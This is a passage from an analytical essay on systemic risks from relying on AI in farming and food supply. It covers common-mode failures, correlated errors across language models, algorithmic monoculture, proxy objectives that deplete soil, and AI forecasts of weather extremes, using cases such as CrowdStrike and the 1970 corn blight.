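Milking 180 cows in 12 hours means milking 15 an hour. If one portable unit handles six cows an hour, the farm needs three units. Two people could run them, but the next milking starts as soon as the first ends, so the farm needs a second pair. If the dairy had kept an old parlour that handled 60 cows an hour, two people could finish in three hours. By hand, a worker might milk four cows an hour, so each round would take 45 hours of labour. The type of fault matters too. On some robots a worker can attach the cups by hand if the camera fails, but that doesn't help if the vacuum pump has failed.

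The need to check the animals is easy to overlook, because the robot may still be milking. Swiss newspapers reported in 2024 that attackers had locked a farmer in the canton of Zug out of his milking robot's data. Milking continued, but he lost data about a pregnant cow. He realised too late that her calf had died in the womb, and the cow also died.

Suppose the same fault stops the robots on all 60 dairies in the region, which share five technicians. Each technician can repair three farms a day, so the last farms wait until the fourth day. If only one dairy's robots fail, it can get a technician within hours, borrow portable units and send some cows to a neighbour. If every dairy's robots fail, the region needs 180 portable units and 240 people to run them, and the neighbours have no help to spare. A farm with the same equipment and staff therefore depends on its robots only when the other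 farms' robots fail too. If the supplier could fix the fault remotely, all 60 farms might recover within an hour, so the region's dependence is also affected by whether the remote connection still works.

### AI and the networks it runs on

Pendleton and colleagues point out that AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other. AI may help run the power grid, water supply and phone networks. The data centres that run AI need electricity, many use water for cooling, and their customers reach them over telecommunications networks.

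The loop is most dangerous if people need the AI to repair the service that the AI needs. Suppose a grid company uses AI software in a distant data centre to plan how to reconnect power stations after a blackout. The data centre has diesel generators, but the phone masts between it and the control room run on batteries that last a few hours. If engineers don't restore power to the masts in that time, they lose the planning software and may take longer to get the masts working again. Grid companies reduce this danger with written restart plans and some power stations that can start without outside electricity. The loop is harmless as long as engineers can follow those plans without the software.

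Such loops also occurred in a Canadian phone outage in July 2022, though again AI is not known to have been the cause. A configuration error cut off more than 12 million customers of the telecoms company Rogers. Its engineers reached their equipment through the core network that had failed, and many staff relied on Rogers phones to talk to each other. The engineers took many hours to find the cause.

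### Could reliance become irreversible?

Kulveit and colleagues look beyond outages to the question of who controls society. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers and taxpayers. That need weakens as AI takes over the work. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further automation. The result could be an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence", even if every AI system does what its owner asks and none tries to seize power.

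In the milder version, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and many people can no longer afford necessities, which would include food. The paper's argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons. It does not measure how close any food company or utility is to this point.

One reply is that operators keep manual modes and can replace suppliers. Sienicki and Sienicki note that handing work to AI does not by itself disempower people, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Organizations can also recover lost skills. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching navigation by the stars but resumed in 2015, partly out of concern about attacks on GPS. It could do so because the books, the sextants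 and people who knew how to use them were still around.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A serious outage could interrupt that progress if companies rehired staff or regulators demanded a manual option in response.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that rules limiting AI will work mainly as stopgaps, because more expensive rules create a stronger incentive to evade them. Their argument seems more convincing for farming than for water supply. A water utility can charge customers for a larger night shift if its regulator agrees, but a dairy farm that sells at the market price has to pay for a spare milking parlour itself, and its competitors may not have one.

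Evidence from operators could help settle the disagreement. If they regularly switched off their AI for as long as it would take to restore after a failure, and kept up supply, that would support the reply. If they stopped these tests because the risk had become too great, or if changing supplier took longer every time, that would strengthen the case for irreversible reliance. It would also help to know how well people can do a job by hand if they have only ever done it with AI. The colonoscopy studies don't show this, because every Norwegian doctor in the trial had performed at least 100 procedures before it began.

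## Common-mode failure: many operators relying on the same system

The 60 dairies with broken robots were in trouble mainly because the robots broke down at the same time. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when many units fail at once because they share a cause. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, calls it common cause failure and defines it as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

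In a cascade, unlike a common-mode failure, one failure causes the next. Imagining that one unit had kept working helps to tell the two apart. If a faulty update stops the milking robots on 60 dairies, keeping one dairy running would not help the other 59, so the failure is common-mode. If a cheese factory then closes for lack of milk, the closure is part of a cascade, because the factory would have stayed open if the farms had kept milking.

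Nuclear engineers have studied common-cause failures for decades, because a reactor relies on backups and a backup is useless if it fails for the same reason as the main system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission names the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island as an example. The backup pumps started as designed, but workers had left the valves on both lines closed, so no water got through for eight minutes.

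### How correlation changes the worst year

Suppose 1,000 farms each have a 2 percent chance of a serious AI error in any year. The expected number of farms with an error is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, whether or not they share a system, because the average depends only on each farm's own chance. Sharing a system changes how far a single year can depart from that average.

The usual measure of that spread is the standard deviation. Let N be the number of farms, p the chance of an error on each, and r the correlation between any two farms. The correlation is 0 if an error on one farm says nothing about the other, and 1 if the two always fail together. The standard deviation is then the square root of

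Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

The part before the square bracket is the spread the farms would have if their errors were independent. The term (N − 1)r comes from pairs of farms. Because 1,000 farms form almost 500,000 pairs, even a small correlation has a large effect.

| Correlation between farms | Expected errors per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |
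| 1 | 20 | 140 |

If errors were independent, 100 farms would practically never fail in the same year. In the last row, all the farms use the same model, so there is a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 fail and a 98 percent chance that none do. The first and last rows both average 1,000 farm errors over 50 years, but in the last row they would typically all happen in a single year.

Patterns of error with the same correlation can carry very different risks of a very bad year. Suppose that about one year in six is bad, and that each farm has a 12 percent chance of an error in a bad year and no chance in other years. The correlation is then 0.1. It is also 0.1 if about 18 of 1,000 farms have an error in a normal year and all 1,000 have one about once in 490 years. The second pattern is far more dangerous, but ten years of records from it would probably look just like independent errors. A good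 safety record is therefore weak evidence that a shared system can't fail everywhere at once.

### What operators can share

Thapa and colleagues describe an AI system as a stack of parts, including data, model weights, software libraries, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. They warn that an attacker who compromises this stack can expose otherwise unrelated organisations at the same time. Accidental faults can do the same, and their effect depends on which part fails.

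| Shared part | Example of a fault | Likely effect on farms |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Few photographs of a new crop disease | Different models miss the same disease |
| Base model | The model confuses kilograms per hectare with pounds per acre | Chatbots with different names give the same wrong dose |
| Software library | A security hole in code that many developers use | Nothing at first, but an attacker could enter many products |
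| Cloud host | A data centre loses its connection | Many services stop at once |
| Update channel | The supplier sends out a faulty update | Machines stop or change their behaviour within hours |
| Sensor or controller | Satellite positioning drifts | Machines of many brands leave their rows |

The solar storm of May 2024 is an example of the last row. A farmer who had bought two brands of tractor as a precaution gained little, because both relied on the same satellites.

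Relying on the same machine-learning library, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch, is less likely to make farms fail together than researchers who studied farm AI in 2022 suggested. They warned that farmers would come to rely on a few such platforms, which would become central points of failure. But these libraries are free collections of code for building and running models, and developers download their own copies, so there is no central service whose outage would stop every farm. The library doesn't determine the advice either. If one company uses PyTorch to train a potato blight model and another uses it to train a nitrogen model for maize, the models learn from different examples and have little reason to make the same mistakes.

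A software library that many operators use is a shared security weakness. For five days in December 2022, people who installed the preview version of PyTorch on Linux computers also received a malicious program that copied files and login keys. The attack did not affect the normal release, so it reached only a small part of PyTorch's users.

The same 2022 article gives a more convincing example. If the same algorithms water, fertilise and inspect large areas planted with one crop variety, a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could over-fertilise all of them, damaging the soil and reducing yields across a region. The farms in this example share the model and its settings, which matter much more than the library.

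### Do different systems make the same mistakes?

An operator who worries about relying on the same model as others can buy a different one. How much that helps depends on whether the two models fail independently. Long before language models existed, software engineers had reason to doubt that different programs do.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of 27 programs. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification, and were told not to discuss it with each other. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. Twenty-three programs got more than 99.9 percent of the cases right, but in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, about 126 such cases would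 be expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Even so, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one case, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time. The experiment is strong evidence that the programs didn't fail independently, but it doesn't show that diversity is worthless.

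Developers train language models on much of the same internet text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) covers 37 models and more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed on the same 160 questions, and on some of these they all chose the same wrong answer.

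These figures don't include how often both models are wrong. Two excellent models may share most of their errors and still fail together less often than two poor ones. Some official answers in public tests are wrong, and two good models that both answer such a question correctly are scored as making the same error. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs. Each employer picked a language model at random to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. Part of this gap is harmless, because every employer should turn down a plainly unsuitable applicant. But even with different models in use, applicants had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

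Forecasting is closer to the way food companies use AI. In the preprint *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since replaced, to estimate the chance of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research. Some of the correlation also arises because the error is calculated by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. If two forecasters independently and reasonably give an event a 30 percent chance and it happens, both have an error of 0.7 in the same direction.

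Spiro then tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open on a forecasting website both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from people learning more about the events. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence. It also studied skilled forecasters, who may be less willing than a hurried farmer to accept a chatbot's answer.

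None of these studies measured farm advice, so we don't know how strongly the errors of two blight models, for example, are correlated. If two models each give a wrong diagnosis in 2 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.04 percent of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in about 1 percent, and a farmer who used the second model to check the first would catch only about half of the first model's mistakes.

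### The corn leaf blight of 1970

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop if all the plants are alike. The best-known American case is the southern corn leaf blight of 1970.

Companies make hybrid maize seed by letting one line of plants pollinate another. Workers normally have to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand from the line being pollinated. In the 1950s breeders adopted a trait called Texas cytoplasm, which saves most of that labour by leaving the plants without fertile pollen. By 1970 about 85 percent of American maize carried it. The crop looked more diverse than it was, because farmers could still choose among many hybrids with different names, suited to different regions.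 Then a new strain of fungus spread that produced a toxin to which plants with this trait were unusually sensitive. Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness in 1961.

The United States lost about 15 percent of its maize to the blight. If all the damage fell on plants with Texas cytoplasm, their yield dropped by about 18 percent on average. That is nearly the one-fifth drop that bad AI advice would have to cause on half the world's maize to match the loss in the Lloyd's scenario. The blight therefore shows that a hidden shared trait can cause losses this severe across a whole country. The missing grain was less than 2 percent of the world's cereal harvest, so there was no famine. Seed companies went back to removing tassels by hand and had replaced most of the vulnerable seed within about two years.

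Chatbots from different companies can resemble those hybrids, since they may all run on the same base model. The comparison is weaker in two respects. The blight also spread like a cascade, because fungal spores travel from field to field, whereas a fault in a shared model is present everywhere from the start. A supplier may also be able to replace a faulty model in an afternoon, while a farmer has to wait a year for new seed.

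### The CrowdStrike update

An ordinary programming error, not AI, caused the largest recent common-mode failure in computing. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers. The update relied on 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. The program tried to read the missing input from memory it wasn't allowed to use, and the computers crashed.

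CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they included many at airlines, banks and hospitals, so the disruption was disproportionately large. Parametrix, an insurance analytics firm, estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. This is several times the dollar figure in California's law, although most of it was lost business rather than damage to property.

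Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the program in case a new one was faulty. This didn't protect them, because the update reached both old and new versions through a separate channel. Repairing the computers took longer than withdrawing the update. Many crashed at every restart before they could download the correction, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. After ten days, about 99 percent of the affected software was back online.

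### How concentrated are farm suppliers?

A few companies supply much of the equipment on large farms. Deere accounts for more than half of American sales of both large tractors and combine harvesters, according to widely quoted estimates from the early 2020s. Two European companies, Lely and DeLaval, make most of the world's milking robots. Rival products can also run on the same cloud provider, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google together sell about three-fifths of the world's cloud computing. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, shops and messaging services for much of a day.

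Market share is only an upper limit on how many farms could fail together, because tractors of one brand differ in age and software, and some have no internet connection. Deere's online platform gives some idea of the possible scale. In 2024 the company reported 455 million "engaged acres", meaning land on which a farmer had recorded at least one field operation on the platform in the past year. That was about 12 percent of the world's roughly 3.9 billion acres of cropland.

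If all this land followed one bad recommendation and lost a fifth of its yield, the world would lose about 2.3 percent of its cereals, assuming the land produces average amounts of grain. That is 70 million tonnes, or 7 percent of today's stocks. If the land were twice as productive as average, the loss would be 14 percent of stocks. Either loss could raise prices sharply, but neither would come close to emptying the world's grain stores. It is also extreme to assume that all this land would follow one recommendation, because farmers who record their harvests on a platform may not let it choose their fertiliser. A single supplier of advice would need a much larger share of the world's land, or a much more damaging error, to cause a food catastrophe through lost yield alone.

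### When a shared system is safer

A supplier with many customers can afford more testing and hears about faults sooner. If a fault affects any given farm once in 50 years, a supplier with 1,000 farms will see about 20 cases a year and can correct the fault for everyone. A supplier with ten farms will wait about five years for its first case. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) similarly suggests that using a single algorithm in hiring may make discrimination easier to detect and remove. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so this partly reassesses his own earlier worry.

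That paper shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it works correctly. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, one after the other. They can rank the candidates themselves or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate. Each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice and loses the benefit of an independent judgement, so the two firms can end up with worse employees than if both had relied on their own rankings. The nearest equivalent in farming is a price forecast. If every grower in a region uses the same forecast and it predicts that onions will be the most profitable crop, too many will plant onions and the price will fall.

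Hedden and Raghavan reply that this loss is modest and appears only under particular conditions. They argue that separate algorithms would make correlated errors anyway, and that a single system could combine several models. In their simulations, a combined system chose slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did. They add that firms can look for new information if the shared algorithm serves them badly. They also cite a proof that, when firms choose freely, the overall result is at least half as good as the best possible one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in hiring markets.

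These arguments apply only partly to critical sectors. In the main hiring models the number of jobs is fixed, so a job that one applicant loses to a shared error is left open for someone else, whereas a shared error in fertiliser advice reduces the total harvest. A guarantee of half the best possible result would also be little reassurance if applied to a country's food supply. Combining several models in one product may improve the advice, but they all stop working if the product's cloud host fails.

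Whether sharing is safer can also depend on the size of failure that matters. Suppose that 1,000 farms switch from separate systems, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of failure, to a shared one with a 0.5 percent chance. The expected number of farm failures falls from 20 a year to five. If each failure does the same damage, the shared system is better. But if the region has only enough technicians and spare equipment to handle failures at 100 farms at once, separate systems would practically never exceed that limit, while any failure of the shared system would, about once in 200 years.

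The shared system is also the better choice in this example if the supplier can restore all 1,000 farms before the animals or crops suffer. For that, the repair channel has to keep working despite the fault, and it did not on many of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed. Early warning helps with faults that appear on one farm at a time, but not with a fault that a certain date, an update or a regional heatwave triggers everywhere at once. A supplier can guard against faulty updates by sending each one to a few farms first and waiting, and CrowdStrike introduced staged releases like this after the crash. But when an update closes a security hole, waiting leaves the remaining farms exposed.

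## Wrong objectives and unfamiliar conditions

A system that runs exactly as its developers intended can still harm many farms by giving bad advice, because its goal leaves out something farmers need or because the season is unlike anything in its training data.

A proxy objective is a measurable goal that a system optimises in place of what its users want. A farmer may want a decent income from land that will still be fertile in thirty years. That is hard to measure, so a developer may train software to maximise tonnes per hectare, which modern harvesters record automatically. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used, such as a heatwave hotter than any in its training data.

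### How maximising yield can wear out a farm

Harvests depend on soil nutrients, groundwater and insects that eat pests. Farmers can often raise this year's yield by depleting one of these, and a system that measures only yield will record a gain. Researchers who studied farm AI in 2022 pointed out that earlier technologies had raised yields while polluting water and creating new pest problems, and warned that AI could intensify this pattern if its developers put yield first. The warning is based on the history of those technologies, as there is no well-documented case of an AI system depleting a region's soil or groundwater.

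Farmers grow cover crops between harvests to protect the soil from erosion, and usually don't sell them. In 2023, Deines and colleagues used satellite images to estimate that American maize fields with cover crops yielded about 5.5 percent less than similar fields without them. A model trained only on yields would learn to advise against cover crops. Following that advice would increase the next harvest but could leave the soil more exposed to erosion.

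Technology meant to save groundwater can lead farmers to use more of it. Farmers in western Kansas installed more efficient sprinklers, partly with public subsidies, and Pfeiffer and Lin found in 2014 that they then pumped more water, in part because they switched to crops that need more water. Schön and colleagues include such rebound effects, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use, among the ways AI could damage the environment. The user's own goal can also lead to greater use. Galaz and colleagues note that many farmers use precision equipment to apply more nitrogen instead of less, hoping for a bigger harvest.

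Pest control can fail because an insecticide also kills the pest's predators. In Indonesia, heavy use of subsidised insecticides contributed to severe outbreaks of the brown planthopper, a rice pest, in the 1970s and 1980s. The government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice in 1986, and harvests did not fall. A model trained on single-season spraying trials would have learned that the insecticides worked, because the outbreaks came later.

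### Two farming plans compared

Suppose plan A yields 10 tonnes in the first season but wears out the soil, so its yield falls by 4 percent each season. Plan B protects the soil and yields 9 tonnes every season.

| Season | Plan A's yield | Plan A's total so far | Plan B's total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 28.8 | 27 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 37.7 | 36 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 54.3 | 54 |
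| 7 | 7.8 | 62.1 | 63 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 83.8 | 90 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 139.5 | 180 |

Plan A's total harvest is higher than plan B's through season six and lower from season seven on. A system scored on each season's harvest starts with A, and it never switches if B always yields a tenth less than A would on the same soil. A's yield drops below 9 tonnes in season four, but by then the soil is so worn that B would yield less than 9 tonnes too.

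Plan A can make sense for a tenant with a five-year lease, who harvests 46.2 tonnes with A and 45 with B. People made such choices long before AI. The objective is wrong only if the user cares about the seventh season and beyond.

A developer could score the plans over 20 seasons instead. The system would then have to predict how each plan changes the soil, and a product with three years of farm records has little data on that. If plan A's yield fell by only 1 percent a season, its total would stay ahead for 22 seasons, longer than most field trials last. A better objective can therefore require a model to make predictions well outside its training data.

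### Weather that breaks records

AI weather models are often more accurate than traditional ones on average, but farmers need forecasts most when the weather is extreme. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) compared several AI models, trained on weather from 1979 to 2017, with HRES, the main physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The researchers divided the globe into grid cells and looked for times in 2020 when the weather in a cell broke its record for that calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave could account for many of these records.

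Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES did better on record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range, with its largest lead at short range. The AI models underestimated the intensity of both record heat and record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang compares this to an "implicit ceiling" at values the models had already seen. The AI models also tended to miss the same records, so a second AI forecast would have been a weak check on the first.

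A proxy objective may explain part of this result. Developers usually train such models to minimise the average squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 or 42 degrees, and the record is 40. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 38, so the model predicts no record even though the chance of one is 50 percent. A physics-based model simulates one possible course of the weather, so it would forecast 42 about half the time.

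Wessel, Spuler and colleagues made this objection in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026). They compared ensembles, which are sets of 50 or more forecasts that show the range of likely weather. In 2022, 39 to 45 percent of heat records over land were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was made. For two AI ensembles, the share was 9 to 21 percent. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9 to 16 percent, but the AI ensembles still did better on broader measures of accuracy.

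The ranking also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Neither side was consistently better against one widely used reconstruction of past weather. The AI ensembles were ahead again when checked against readings from 5,778 weather stations, but half of the heat records were still hotter than anything they had forecast. Wessel and colleagues studied only heat in one year, so their results may not hold for frost or heavy rain.

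Zhang, who led the original study, also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared single forecasts for 2022. It found that HRES missed 47 percent of heat records, while three AI models missed 70 to 82 percent. But HRES also gave many more false alarms. For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES forecast 152, of which 53 were correct. The AI model Aurora forecast 38, of which 27 were correct.

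Which forecast is better depends on what the warning is for. Suppose a fruit grower runs sprinklers to cool the trees whenever the forecast shows a record, and that this prevents all the damage. With HRES, the grower runs the sprinklers 114 more times and avoids 26 more losses. HRES is the better choice if a loss costs more than about 4.4 times as much as running the sprinklers.

Biegert and colleagues also found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes and differed mainly in how often they forecast them. Developers can correct much of that difference afterwards. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied such a correction and found that AI models had greater potential accuracy on records. The 2025 finding is therefore a good reason to distrust farm heat or frost alarms that rely on a single, uncorrected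 AI forecast, but not AI forecasting in general.

### From laboratory leaves to field leaves

Plant-disease classifiers can lose most of their accuracy outside the laboratory. Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained models on PlantVillage, a public collection of 54,306 leaf photographs with plain backgrounds. The best model identified both the crop and the disease correctly in 99.35 percent of the photographs held back for testing. On two sets of about 120 images each from online sources such as agricultural extension services, accuracy fell to about 31 percent. Random guessing among the 38 possible answers would have been right less than 3 percent of the time, so the model had learned something about disease, but not enough for a farmer to rely on it.

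Ten years later, models trained on the same photographs still have this problem. In *AgriSense* (2026), accuracy fell from 99.3 percent on PlantVillage to 27.2 percent on 238 images from another source. The model was a vision transformer. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) found that this newer design handles field images better than older networks do, but the *AgriSense* result shows that the design alone doesn't solve the problem. *TinyCNN* (2026) mapped which parts of a picture influenced the model's answer and found that when accuracy dropped, the influence shifted from the leaf to the background.

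Training on field photographs greatly improves how well models diagnose crop disease in the field. In *AgriPath*, Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) tested models on 65 combinations of crop and disease, keeping laboratory and field images separate. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses cases or wrongly reports them. Two conventional image networks trained only on laboratory images scored about 97 on other laboratory images but only 4 and 6 on field images. Adding field images to the training raised their field scores to 70 and 75. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) gives a similar range, 60 to 75 percent accuracy, for single networks on another collection of photographs from natural settings.

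Even the laboratory scores can be too high. PlantVillage includes several pictures of some leaves, so a random split can put one picture in the training set and a near-copy in the test set. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) gives this as one reason to treat its classifier's 99.87 percent accuracy as optimistic. Mohanty and colleagues kept pictures known to show the same leaf in the same set, so near-copies probably don't explain much of their result.

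Some tools do work well outdoors. In a field test of *LMRNet*, a model for leaf diseases of mountain rice, a phone app recognised 29 of 30 healthy leaves. A narrow tool for one crop may work better in the field than a general one, but 30 photographs are too few to measure an error rate of a few percent.

### Language models as farm advisers

There is less evidence on the advice farmers get from chatbots. On AgriEval, a 2025 test based on Chinese university exams and coursework in agriculture, most of the 51 language models tested struggled to reach 60 percent. Dongre and colleagues (2025) built the MIRAGE test from real questions that people had sent to American extension experts, many with photographs. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, correctly identified the plant, pest or disease in fewer than half the cases.

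Mooraj and colleagues also tried small general-purpose models that can read images but had no special training in crop disease. The best of them scored 67 when given four answers to choose from. A smaller version of the same model scored 25, largely because most of its replies contained no usable answer. After training on laboratory and field photographs, the larger version scored 78 on field images, slightly more than the conventional networks trained on the same photographs.

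All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. But naming a disease is only part of advising a farmer, who also needs to know whether treatment is worth the cost and which products are legal and available nearby. None of these tests measured how much yield farmers gain or lose by following the models' advice.

Advice that is correct for one farm can also be wrong for another. Galaz and colleagues describe how a system designed for a large industrial farm could give damaging advice on a small one. For example, a chatbot trained mostly on guides for irrigated hybrid maize may recommend a fertiliser dose whose cost a farmer growing rain-fed local maize can't recover at harvest. Galaz and colleagues add that models built on past ecological conditions are likely to fail as the climate and ecosystems change.

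### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

Hospitals had similar trouble with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered the model, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021. That year, Wong and colleagues published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. In the Michigan test, it did so 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the alarm setting the researchers examined, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18 percent of all stays.

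Differences between hospitals may explain some of this gap, but the model also relied on a poor proxy for sepsis, which its developers had based on billing codes and the time when doctors began treatment. The model used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, so it could score well by recognising cases that doctors already suspected. A 2024 study at Michigan, which used a different method, found that the model's ranking was right 87 percent of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 53 percent of the time for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. By then, Epic had released a revised model with a different definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

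### Would farmers notice?

Farmers watch their crops and, as the small poll of American producers suggests, are often sceptical of software, so they may well notice poor advice and stop following it. How well this works depends on how soon the damage becomes visible.

| Poor advice | First sign | When it appears | Can the farmer still save this season's crop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little nitrogen on maize | Yellow lower leaves | Within weeks | Often, with a second dose |
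| Wrong treatment for potato blight | The disease keeps spreading | Within days | Only by acting very quickly |
| Planting just before a hard frost | Dead seedlings | Within days | Partly, by replanting |
| Too much nitrogen | Nitrate in wells | Often after years | The crop may look healthy |
| The same weedkiller every year | More weeds survive | After several seasons | Partly, with another product |
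| Pumping faster than an aquifer refills | Wells need to be deeper | Often after years | Yes, until the water runs short |
| Slow loss of soil fertility | Yields fall behind | After many seasons | The loss is too small to see |

The objection is strong for the first three rows, because the farmer can see the problem and connect it to the advice. A farmer who loses a potato field to blight is unlikely to trust the app next year. The objection is weaker for the other rows, where the advice may look successful for years.

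Suppose the weather typically moves a farm's yield up or down by 10 percent from year to year. By the usual statistical standard, the farmer would need about seven seasons of records to distinguish plan A's 4 percent decline from chance. Distinguishing a 1 percent decline would take about 17 seasons.

Comparing neighbouring farms is faster because they have had much the same weather. If half the farms in a district followed plan A and half followed plan B, a shrinking gap between them could reveal the damage within a few years. If every farm follows plan A, this comparison is impossible, so the wide use of one system can both spread a slow error and make it harder to detect.

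### How poor advice could add to a food shortage

A system that is helpful on average can still make the worst year worse. Suppose AI advice guides a quarter of the world's cereal production. It raises yields by 3 percent in nine years out of ten, but in the other, a year of record heat, it leads farmers to plant the wrong varieties and lowers their yields by 10 percent. The average gain is still 1.7 percent a year, so farmers have good reason to keep using the advice.

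If the heat alone cuts the world's harvest by 10 percent, the bad advice cuts it by roughly another 2 percent, or about 70 million tonnes. The total loss would be about 370 million tonnes, or 38 percent of today's cereal stocks, compared with 31 percent from the heat alone. The stocks could still cover it, so the number of people who went hungry would again depend mostly on prices and export bans. In each ordinary year, the advice would have added more than 20 million tonnes to the harvest. Three such years would make up for the extra loss, but only if someone had stored the grain.

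Slow damage to soil and aquifers could add to the shortage in the same year. Soil that has lost organic matter generally holds less water, so its crops suffer sooner in a drought. Farmers who have pumped an aquifer dry in ordinary years can't irrigate from it when the rain fails, and some aquifers take centuries to refill. If a widely used system had encouraged farmers in several producing regions to deplete their soil and water, a drought across those regions would reduce all their harvests more than it otherwise would have.

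## Cascades: failures that spread between systems and sectors

A faulty fertiliser model mostly harms the farms that use it, but a cascade, in which one failure causes the next, can also harm people who don't use the system that failed first. Thapa and colleagues' review adds that AI can create paths for a cascade between systems that aren't physically connected. For example, an error in a flood-warning service will reach a haulage company if the company's software uses the warnings to plan routes.

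### Complex interaction and tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, because they combine two properties. One is complex interaction, which means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The other is tight coupling, which means that steps have to follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and few substitutes if one fails. Together, these properties leave operators little time to work out a fault that is hard to understand.

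Perrow's main example of a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling was the nuclear power station. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a lecturer who falls ill can give the lecture next week. Critics replied that air traffic control and aircraft carriers have both properties and very good safety records, so training and organisation must matter too. The properties are also hard to measure, so the theory is more useful for identifying where accidents might happen than for predicting how often they will.

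Chilled food distribution has both properties. Cows produce milk every day, fresh milk keeps for only a week or two, and lorries leave the depot in timed slots. The depot's cooling, stock records and delivery plans may all rely on one computer network, so a network fault can look like a refrigeration fault. A grain store is much more loosely coupled. Dry grain keeps for months, and if a fan fails, the manager usually has days or weeks to find the warm patch and move the grain. The coupling is tighter at harvest, when wet grain arrives faster than the dryer can process it and may spoil while it waits.

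### The cascade ratio

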